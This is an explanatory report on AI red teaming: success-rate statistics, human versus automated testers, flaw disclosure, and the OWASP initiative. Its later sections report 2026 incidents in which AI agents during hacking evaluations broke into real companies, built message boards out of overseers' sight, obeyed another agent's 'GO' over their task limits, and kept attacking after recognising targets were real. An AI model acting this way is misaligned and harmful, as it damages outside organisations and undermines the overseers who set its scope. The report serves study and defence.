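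The claim that the events teach people has some support, since the security engineer and Farley both left DEF CON able to do something they could not do when they arrived. It is harder to establish whether the events make products safer. The 2023 conversations don't identify the developers, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a particular company fixed what the players found. The 2024 organisers have a better answer to the charge that the events are publicity, because they published every change to OLMo's model card, including the new warning about legal advice. But OLMo was already among the most open language models, and its developer had less to lose from a public list of flaws than a company selling a chatbot would.

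## Measuring attacks and comparing human with automated testers

Suppose a tester gets the pharmacy's chatbot to reveal another customer's prescriptions. A security professional would save the conversation, repeat the attack to check that it was not a fluke, and report it, because one working exploit is a complete result in security work. A machine learning researcher would measure how often the attack works and report a success rate with a margin of error, which the pharmacy could use to see whether this month's chatbot is safer than last month's.

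AI red teams traditionally reported examples of failures, but they increasingly report failure rates too. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue that people often compare rates that do not measure the same thing. They do not object to red teaming that only looks for examples to serve as an "existence proof" that a failure is possible.

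### The attack success rate and the number of attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a language model or a simple program. If testers make 20 attempts at each of 50 goals, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 2%. But many papers use the same name for the share of goals that testers achieved at least once. In this example, that share would be 40% if each success achieved a different goal, but only 2% if they all achieved the same one.

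The share of goals an attacker achieves rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a chatbot that resists 98% of attempts (p = 2%) has about a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts.

The same formula shows how little a test with no successful attacks proves. If the true success rate were 3%, 100 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. Testers who see 100 failures can therefore rule out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A true rate of 0.5% would fit that result well, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

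Some published comparisons don't account for the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. The study's method got 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the rival got a single response. With a 1% chance of success per response, 392 responses would give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

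Repeating a harmful request can work surprisingly well, even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. None succeeded when sent once. When the researchers sent each request 100 times, a language model acting as judge found at least one harmful reply to half of them, and the researchers' own informal reading put the share at about 42%. Anyone who claims that a jailbreak works within 100 tries should therefore compare it with sending the same request 100 times without the jailbreak. The exact figures matter less, since the experiment used one small model and the researchers did not repeat all of it.

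The *Beam Model Technical Report* distinguishes the success rate per attempt from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, an automated tester's attempts rarely succeeded, but with enough persistence it could still succeed in most scenarios. A developer who published only the success rate per attempt would make such a model look much safer than it is against a determined attacker.

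### Why real attempts are not independent

Some requests get past a model much more easily than others, so the average success rate per try isn't enough to predict how many requests will succeed after repeated tries. Suppose one request in 50 always works and the other 49 never do. The average success rate is 2%, and trying every request 50 times still gets only 2% of them past the model. If every try independently had a 2% chance of working, 50 tries at each request would get about 64% of the requests through. If half the requests had a 4% chance per try and the other half had none, the total would be about 44%.

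An attacker can also learn from each refusal and change the next message, so the fortieth attempt may have a better chance of success than the first. Such an attacker could do better than the 64% that the formula gives.

A clean test is also weaker evidence when its attempts resemble each other. Suppose the 100 failed attempts were ten different attacks, each sent ten times, and that repeating an attack always gives the same result. The testers have effectively made only ten attempts, and after ten failures the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. Even 100 different attacks cover only the ideas the testers had, so the 3% limit does not apply to an attacker with a better idea.

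In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for differences between requests by giving each its own chance of success. They assume these chances follow a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When N is large, the share of requests broken within N attempts is then roughly 1 − C × N^(−α), where C depends on α and β. When α is small, many requests are almost impossible to break, so extra attempts add successes slowly.

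The researchers estimated α from 100 attempts per request and used it to predict the results of 1,000. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. One attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a company that ranked the two by single attempts could have prepared for the wrong one. Their model treats repeated attempts at the same request as independent, so it does not describe an attacker who learns from earlier ones.

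### How the prompts and the judge change the rate

Testers can get a high success rate by asking for things that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be acceptable. A model that answered the two acceptable prompts would look unsafe even though its answers were allowed.

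A judge's mistakes can make equally safe systems look different. In an example from the same paper, half of the attacks on each of two chatbots succeed, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each chatbot's replies. For every 100 replies from the first chatbot, the judge recognises 38 of the 50 real successes and wrongly counts 8 failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46%. For every 100 from the second, it recognises 45 real successes and wrongly counts 15 failures, so it reports 60%.

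The expected measured success rate is T × a + F × (1 − a), where a is the true rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. False alarms matter most when a system is fairly safe. With a true rate of 1%, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures would produce a measured rate of about 6%.

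Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger effect when they scored eight attack methods on three small open models. One method translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. It scored 96.0%, the highest of the eight, when any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success. It scored 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model checked whether the replies were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

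The judges differ in more than strictness. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, scored the translation method at 62.7%, far higher than the language model did. But it scored a method based on fictional stories at 0%, compared with the language model's 37.3%. People would have to label the individual replies to find out which judge made which mistakes.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that researchers write a threat model before choosing the prompts and judge they will use to estimate the attack success rate. The threat model would define success, describe the range of harmful goals and how common each is, and set out the attacker's resources. They also want researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. Nguyen and colleagues add that testers should show how success grows with the number of attempts, so that readers can apply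 the result to attackers with more or less time.

### People and programs on the same challenges

These problems also affect comparisons between human and automated testers. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) at Dreadnode analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, the company's practice site. The attempts covered 30 challenges from February 2024 to March 2025. Users typically had to get a language model to reveal something it was supposed to protect. They could type into a chat window or send messages from a program.

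Users chose their own methods and challenges, so the study was not an experiment. The researchers worked out afterwards who had used automation. They began with rules, such as treating more than 40 messages in a minute as automated, and then used a statistical classifier and two language models to examine less obvious cases. They admit that these methods probably labelled some manual work as automated.

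Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge eventually solved it in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand, where a case is one user trying one challenge. Only 347 of about 6,600 cases involved automation. The success rate was 76.9% in the 160 fully automated cases and 63.1% in the 187 that combined automated and manual sessions. Across all users, only 1.97% of individual messages succeeded, although users solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried.

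The difference between 69.5% and 47.6% does not measure the effect of automation alone, because people who can write an attack program may also know more about language models. Programs also make more attempts, and the comparison did not adjust for that. One automated session in the paper succeeded on its 614th attempt, while a person working by hand solved another challenge on the twelfth. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 95% in 614 attempts and about 6% in 12. Making more attempts is still a real advantage, because attackers can use programs too.

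Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues describe manual work as 5.2 times faster, though these medians give a ratio of nearly eight. They point out that someone who can solve a challenge in a few minutes has little reason to write a program. People therefore tended to use automation on harder challenges, which would have taken longer anyway.

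Manual work had a higher success rate, by more than one percentage point, on four of the 30 challenges:

| Challenge | Success by hand | Success with automation | Users who automated (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | 33% | 27% | 15 |
| squeeze2 | 57% | 50% | 6 |
| librarian | 41% | 25% | 4 |
| squeeze3 | 9% | 0% | 2 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's rounded percentages. With so few automated users, a single extra success would have reversed most of these results. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits systematic searches, while people sometimes do better when a task needs creative reasoning. That is plausible, but their timings do not fully support it. On one challenge they class as systematic exploration, people working by hand took 3.9 minutes and automated users took 25.8.

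### AI agents as testers

Automated testers used to be programs that people wrote for the purpose, but some are now agents that plan their own attacks. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 12 models the same instructions and starter code that people receive on Crucible. The agents attempted 70 challenges, usually with ten runs at each. The best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges at least once but succeeded in only 46.9% of its runs.

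People solved some challenges that no agent did. One was extractor2, solved by 99 of the 444 people who tried it. Only 4 of 69 people solved another challenge, turtle, while three of the models each solved it in one run out of ten. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones might well solve more.

The paper's claim that agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient on hard challenges is much weaker. It measures human time from a person's first message to the solution, including any nights or weeks away from the computer. On one easy challenge, people took an average of 41.6 hours and agents about a minute. But 82% of people solved that challenge, and the same company's other paper reports a median of 1.5 minutes for successful manual work across its challenges. A few people who came back days later could account for most of the 41.6-hour average.

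*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) offers a more direct comparison. It evaluated ten security professionals, six existing agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS on the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional penetration tester. Agents were good at checking machines systematically and pursuing several attacks at once, but they raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical interfaces. The targets were ordinary computers, not AI systems, so the results may not apply to attacks on a chatbot.

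Automation saves less work when it produces false alarms, because someone has to check them. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which describes an automated search for attacks, one set-up produced 26 findings, five of them real, and another produced seven, three of them real. A company that counted findings would prefer the first set-up, but its staff would have to check 21 false alarms instead of four to get two more real attacks. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* points out that the field has no standard definition of success.

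A tester that succeeds often may keep finding the same way in. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which AI agents attacked one target, deliberately kept unchanged. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs. A company would choose Gemini Flash-Lite to confirm a known weakness, but GPT-4o-mini could be more useful for finding as many ways in as possible.

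Rewarding success can make this problem worse. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained one language model to attack another and rewarded it only for succeeding. Over three training runs, the attacker's success rate rose while its attacks became less varied. The experiment covered only 26 kinds of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic's crowdworkers and the prize-seekers at DEF CON responded similarly to rewards.

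Agents can save testers much routine work, but nobody has measured the saving well. Dheekonda and colleagues say that their agent reduces weeks of preparation to hours. It reached a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout without a person writing any code. However, they did not give a human team the same goals and time, so we cannot tell whether people would have found more, fewer or different failures. Their employer, Dreadnode, also published both papers on Crucible, so all three papers share the same commercial interest.

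People still influence what an automated tester finds, because they write its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* tested this with instructions from five real exercises with human testers, rewritten into 45 versions that differed in the harm they named and how precisely they named it. The same automated attacker used all 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the broad type of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as the 1.31 for changing the model under attack.

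More specific instructions did not always make attacks more successful. When the instructions named physical harm in general, 14.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.5% when they named one specific physical harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. A well-guarded model may refuse an obvious request for a dangerous recipe but answer a vaguer one.

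Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). The evidence for these two effects is weaker because the researchers did not add or remove the examples and definitions themselves, and the original instructions also differed in other ways. Both patterns still held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced model.

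The researchers conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers were told to do. If the exact instructions could help an attacker, they suggest publishing a description instead. Although a model scored the replies, the researchers still read some of them to understand the results, and came across accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

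## Reporting flaws and keeping tests within bounds

A company's own red team can give its findings to the people who built the product. An outsider who finds the same flaw may not know whom to tell, or whether the company will welcome the report or sue her. Even a company's own testers may not know whom to tell when the flaw is in another company's product.

### How security researchers report a software bug

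Security professionals deal with this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Suppose one vendor sells a prescription-ordering program to several hundred pharmacies, and a researcher notices that anyone can see other customers' orders by changing a number in the web address. The disclosure would usually go like this:

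1. The researcher writes down the program's version and the steps that reproduce the flaw, and sends them privately to the vendor's security contact. She looks at no more records than she needs to prove her point.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, repeats the steps and judges how serious the flaw is.
3. The two agree on a date for publication, often about 90 days away. If the vendor doesn't answer, or several vendors use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon can step in.
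4. The vendor corrects the code, and the flaw gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.
5. The vendor releases the new version with a notice, and the researcher publishes her account.
6. The pharmacies install the new version. Anyone responsible for their security can check the version number to see which ones have not.

Delaying publication gives the vendor time to repair the program before criminals hear about the flaw. The vendor has a reason to hurry if there is a deadline, because the researcher may then publish even if the vendor has done nothing.

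### The same steps with a jailbreak

Now suppose the researcher finds a way of wording questions that gets chatbots from four companies to explain how to forge a prescription. She has to write four reports, and the companies may want different information or have no address for this kind of report. Thousands of other businesses have built products on the same models, and she can't find out who they are.

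A developer may also have trouble reproducing the flaw. If the wording works in 30% of attempts, a developer who tries it twice has a 49% chance of seeing only refusals. The report therefore needs to include the number of attempts and successes, as well as the exact version of the model, because the developer may have changed the model since the test.

Agreeing on a publication date is harder still, because the flaw may never be completely fixed. If the researcher publishes after 90 days, she may be giving others a method that still works. If she never publishes, the pharmacy that relies on one of these models won't know that it needs other safeguards.

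The last step can be easier than with ordinary software. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. But if people can download the model, the developer can't recall their copies. Sinha and colleagues note that flaws in such models cannot be mitigated after release.

They also describe a case in which telling one company was not enough. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and reported it to OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Better coordination might have prevented this, though a warning helps only if the other company is willing to act on it.

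### Recording a flaw that nobody can fully repair

Security professionals have some experience with flaws that can't be fully patched. Spectre is a family of vulnerabilities in modern processors, which save time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting them early. These predictions can leave traces that allow one program to recover another's secrets. There is no known general fix that preserves this speed, so the industry patches against known attacks, makes others harder to carry out and adds further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues propose handling AI flaws in the same way.

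AI red teams could record a general problem as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. Security professionals already keep two such lists. CWE describes kinds of weakness, such as failing to check what a user types, and CVE lists particular cases in particular products. Instructions hidden in documents would be a class, and white text that fools one recruiter's AI assistant would be a vulnerability. The assistant's developer could fix that vulnerability by removing invisible text before the model reads an application. The class would stay open, so an employer should still have a person check before the assistant rejects anyone.

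This improves on a single list of "fixed" and "unfixed" flaws, because a developer could no longer imply that it had solved prompt injection by blocking one example. It would also help with disclosure deadlines. A tester could publish the class of flaw early, so companies could design around it, and withhold the exact wording of an attack for longer. Sinha and colleagues say that disclosing unpatchable flaws may require more time and more parties than usual, especially for models that anyone can download.

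The comparison with Spectre is weak, though, because nobody can say for certain why a jailbreak's wording works. Engineers know how Spectre works, so they can usually tell whether a new attack belongs to the same family. Two testers may disagree about whether a paraphrased jailbreak is a new vulnerability or the old one, and Sinha and colleagues offer no rule for deciding. The judges of the 2024 flaw reports at DEF CON faced a similar problem when testers mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each.

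Their other precedent, the Border Gateway Protocol, is a warning. Networks use it to share routes for internet traffic. It is insecure by design, but too much now depends on it for anyone to replace it. They think AI systems are not yet locked into insecure designs in this way, and that regulation or financial incentives may be necessary to prevent it.

### Whether AI flaws need their own channel

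People who want separate arrangements for AI point to gaps in the existing ones. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), written by specialists in software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy, argues that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind that of software security. It proposes standard flaw reports and rules of engagement for outside researchers, so that developers can reproduce the flaws and sort the reports. It also recommends that developers run broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for testers. Because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, it also proposes a shared system for sending a report to everyone the flaw may affect.

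The shared system would help most with the forged prescriptions, because the researcher could send one report and the coordinator could pass it to all four developers and perhaps to businesses that use their models. The broad scope matters more for the woman on warfarin, because security staff might otherwise close her pharmacist's report about the ibuprofen answer.

Sinha and colleagues oppose a separate centre for AI flaws. Reporting adds some support to their case for a single practice, because the person who finds a flaw often can't tell where the fault lies. If a planted message makes an email assistant forward private emails, the finder could report it to the model's developer as a prompt injection or to the mail tool's developer as a missing permission check. With two centres, each might decide that the report belongs to the other.

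A single place to send reports, with specialists from different fields reviewing them, would address most of the concerns on both sides. The finder would not need to diagnose the flaw, and a pharmacist could still judge the medical advice. But it would cost more than adding an AI category to an existing form, and someone would have to pay for specialists in every field where people use chatbots.

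### Legal protection and rewards for testers

An outsider who tests a chatbot may break the developer's terms of use just by asking for something forbidden. The company can close her account, and in some countries she may also face legal risk under computer misuse laws. Sinha and colleagues found that leading developers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith research. They want companies to protect it and to let testers publish after a grace period. In return, testers should stay within agreed limits and follow the disclosure rules.

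In the United States, the Department of Justice told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing an account. It also deals with security flaws, so someone who tests a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice can't be sure it covers her. HackerOne tried to fill this gap in January 2026 with a standard promise, which companies can adopt, to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised. The promise protects only people who test the products of companies that have adopted it.

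Rewards for reporting flaws, known as bug bounties, also leave gaps. Google's programme for AI flaws, opened in October 2025, offered to pay for attacks that make a product leak private data or take a harmful action. It excluded jailbreaks and harmful content, which Google asked people to report through the products' own feedback forms. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that would reliably defeat its safeguards against questions about weapons of mass destruction. Both choices are understandable, because rewarding every embarrassing answer would take too much money and too many reviewers, but neither programme would have rewarded the pharmacist for reporting the ibuprofen answer.

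### Hacking tests that reached real companies

Rules of engagement protect outsiders as well as the client by keeping testers away from other people's computers. In the summer of 2026, AI developers found that some of their tests had gone beyond such limits. The developers were measuring how well their models could hack, not red teaming a product, so the model played the attacker and its targets were supposed to be simulated. These tests still depended on the agreements that govern a cyber engagement, and on someone enforcing them.

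Anthropic disclosed the first of its cases on 30 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were playing capture the flag in environments from Irregular, a security company that builds such tests. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

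In four of the six runs, the imaginary target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that was scanning new packages for malware. The third model, an internal one, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real.

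The machines should have been isolated from the internet but were not. The instructions also described the environment wrongly and did not limit where the model could look for the flag. A human penetration tester would normally have a list of permitted addresses and would probably have asked before attacking a website that was not on it. No one watched the tests closely enough to stop them. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem.

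Anthropic says that both companies could have checked the connections and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that it is making repairs as if the responsibility were its own. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it saw the first signs. Four days later, it told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic has promised to monitor test transcripts more widely and vet its test suppliers more strictly.

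Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. These contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and used Claude to read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as serious as the four. This search was much wider than the first, but Anthropic was still examining its own models, and it used one of them to read the transcripts.

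Other developers used the same supplier. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised real systems during Irregular's tests. An Irregular spokesperson described the three cases as the same problem with the test environment and said there were no open issues, but would not say whether the problem had affected other clients. Developers hire outside firms partly to get more varied and independent tests than they could build themselves. When several developers hire the same firm, one mistake by that firm can affect all their models, and an organisation that one of those models broke into may depend on that model's developer to tell it about the breach.

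### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case began in a test environment that OpenAI ran itself. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test requires a model to exploit a known weakness in software and retrieve a flag to prove it. OpenAI had switched off many of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so it was relying on isolation to keep them away from outside systems.

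The agents were isolated from direct internet access, but they could all install software from a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents first used this service to leave each other messages during training in May, and then found ways to reach the internet through it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop. A separate technical report from OpenAI gives the dates:

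- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the internal service down. OpenAI found that they had gained an administrator's powers, took the service offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It also reported the flaw they had used to JFrog, the company that makes the software.
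- On 7 July, the cyber tests resumed. The next day agents found another way out and built a new message board.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the attack public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the two events on 20 July and stopped the ExploitGym runs.

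The report to JFrog is a good example of coordinated disclosure, and the two companies later checked the fixes together. But patching the software did not change the agents' tendency to look for another way out, and OpenAI restarted the tests before the people leading the response understood what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's own report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

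OpenAI was responsible for the isolation, the monitoring and the decision to continue. It has since said it is setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and approve a restart. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the approach taken on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. It had such monitors before, but they were not running on these tests.

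OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. They may well have helped, but OpenAI also says it improved its monitoring using what it learned from this investigation, so the monitors may not detect a different attack as well.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one came from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

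Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, they worked out how to produce any flag without attacking the software. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Others refused to take part. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over whether it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. In a cyber engagement, only the client can widen the scope. OpenAI says it is now training its models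 to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task turns out to be impossible.

Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned AI systems seemed to pose very little risk so far, or to misbehave only in artificial scenarios. The attack on Hugging Face also began in an artificial scenario, but it spread beyond it.

The investigation provides much stronger evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's handling of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's planned repairs as out of scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July. METR gives 26 June as the start, but says nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The account of the decision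 on 27 June therefore relies on OpenAI's word, although the company had little to gain by inventing it.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly because there was far too much material for three people to read. METR admits that the AI agents it used for much of the analysis were often unreliable. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

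On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that a first scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its own tests.

### When the model knows that the target is real

Anthropic argued in July that its cases were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had been told that nothing around them was real. It thought clear instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Later findings about Mythos 5 make that explanation look incomplete.

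In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) summarises the reviews that the institute and Anthropic published on 23 October. The model was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts did not work, it submitted malicious code to the GitHub project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed.

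The institute then told the model repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it could harm them, and continued. In other cases, its reasoning treated the real target as simulated. Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays started partway through a test that had already gone wrong, so 83% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 would attack outsiders in tests generally. Still, the large gap between the models suggests that training affects whether a model respects a limit.

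Most human testers know that they can lose their job or go to prison for ignoring the rules of engagement. A written scope doesn't deter a model in the same way. Testers should still write one, because some models stop when they learn that a target is real. Testers also have to block connections to systems outside the scope and give someone the authority to end the test.

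## How the OWASP initiative was formed and who takes part

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, has been writing advice that any company can use for free, including those that have never tested an AI system. The advice covers whom to involve, what limits to set and how to judge the results. Many of the red teaming initiative's working documents are public, so outsiders can see who started it, what they argued about and who pays for it.

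### From a list of risks to a way of testing

OWASP is a US non-profit foundation whose members elect a board of seven, according to OWASP's *Global Board*. Volunteers write its guidance. Its best-known publications are "Top 10" lists, each covering the most serious risks in one kind of software. Trend Micro, a security company that sponsors the work, says a small group of security professionals and AI researchers began the Top 10 project for applications built on large language models in May 2023.

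Developers can learn from the list that prompt injection is a risk, but not how many poisoned documents to try or who should judge the replies. In June 2024 two project members, Sankar and Dunn (2024), proposed a new initiative to fill this gap. They wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* that the list answered the "what" question and the initiative would answer the "how". They called AI red teaming "still a black art" because nobody had properly defined or standardised the methods, the tests, how to interpret the results or how to fix the problems found.

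Krishna Sankar and Sandy Dunn drew on AI research and policy as well as security. The organisers' report on the 2023 DEF CON exercise gave them the idea that red teaming tests both a model and its safeguards, and can supply evidence for judging standards. They quoted an international scientific report on advanced AI, which warned that all current methods of reducing risk have limitations. They also wanted red teams to reuse test suites such as those in Inspect, a tool from what is now the UK AI Security Institute. A red team would run these standard tests on the model first, then test the whole application, including the documents it retrieves.

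Their proposal lists four differences between AI red teaming and the traditional kind, and two of these affect who should take part. First, many of the people who use the results are machine learning engineers, who may retrain the model or change how it retrieves documents. Second, whether an answer counts as a failure depends on the application. Sankar and Dunn point out that a model's inventions can be useful in drug discovery, whereas an invented fact about warfarin could kill a pharmacy's customer. A team therefore needs someone who understands the application. (Their history is less reliable. They credit NIST with coining the term "AI red teaming", although Brundage and colleagues had called for a community of AI red teaming professionals in 2020.)

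The proposal went through three versions in a week. John Sotiropoulos, who worked on how the project's guidance fitted with outside standards, commented on the second that vulnerability scanning and evaluation are different things. He argued that new vulnerabilities will emerge however much developers improve a model. The third version, dated 14 June, divides the work into three parts:

- adversarial attacks and vulnerability scanning, which concern the security of the operator
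- evaluations of bias, toxic language and misinformation, which concern the safety of users
- evaluations of what the model knows, which concern whether users can trust its answers

The DEF CON organiser who thought red teaming needs an adversary would probably have applied the term only to the first part. Sankar and Dunn kept all three parts and put "evaluation" in the initiative's name. This accommodated both communities but left the limits of red teaming undefined.

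Sotiropoulos also doubted the value of a later goal, which was to produce tables matching OWASP's risks to other organisations' frameworks. He said few people used such tables except those compiling compliance documents or vendor reports.

### Writing the first guide

OWASP published its call for volunteers, *Red Teaming*, on 12 September 2024. It addressed the call to "AI hackers, tech wizards, and code sorcerers" and promised them a chance to show off their skills to security chiefs, risk advisers, developers and threat analysts. Anyone with expertise could join, but the jokes about hoodies and fast typing suited people who already went to hacker conventions. A researcher who studies why training produces unreliable models might not have thought the call was meant for her.

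The group held its first call on 18 September and planned to meet every two weeks. According to the slides it used that autumn, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming Initiative* (2024), volunteers could write whatever they thought the guide needed in separate documents, without worrying about style, overlap or relevance, and one person would merge the results. A colleague who signed himself Steve, presumably the project's leader Steve Wilson, advised them to keep the first version "tight, and focused". He wrote that many other groups were working on the subject and that it was better to publish something soon than to take forever.

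The agenda for 7 November included working with the Cloud Security Alliance and Synack, a company that sells security testing. Synack's representative had a "bench" of red teamers who could add to the guide and check it. People from both organisations had also shared drafts of a separate guide to testing for the Top 10 risks. According to the slides, this would be "arguably more pen testing", but many executives "don't know the diff". Sankar and Dunn had insisted in June that AI red teaming was not penetration testing, but five months later the group was willing to blur the distinction for a document it could finish quickly and companies would find useful.

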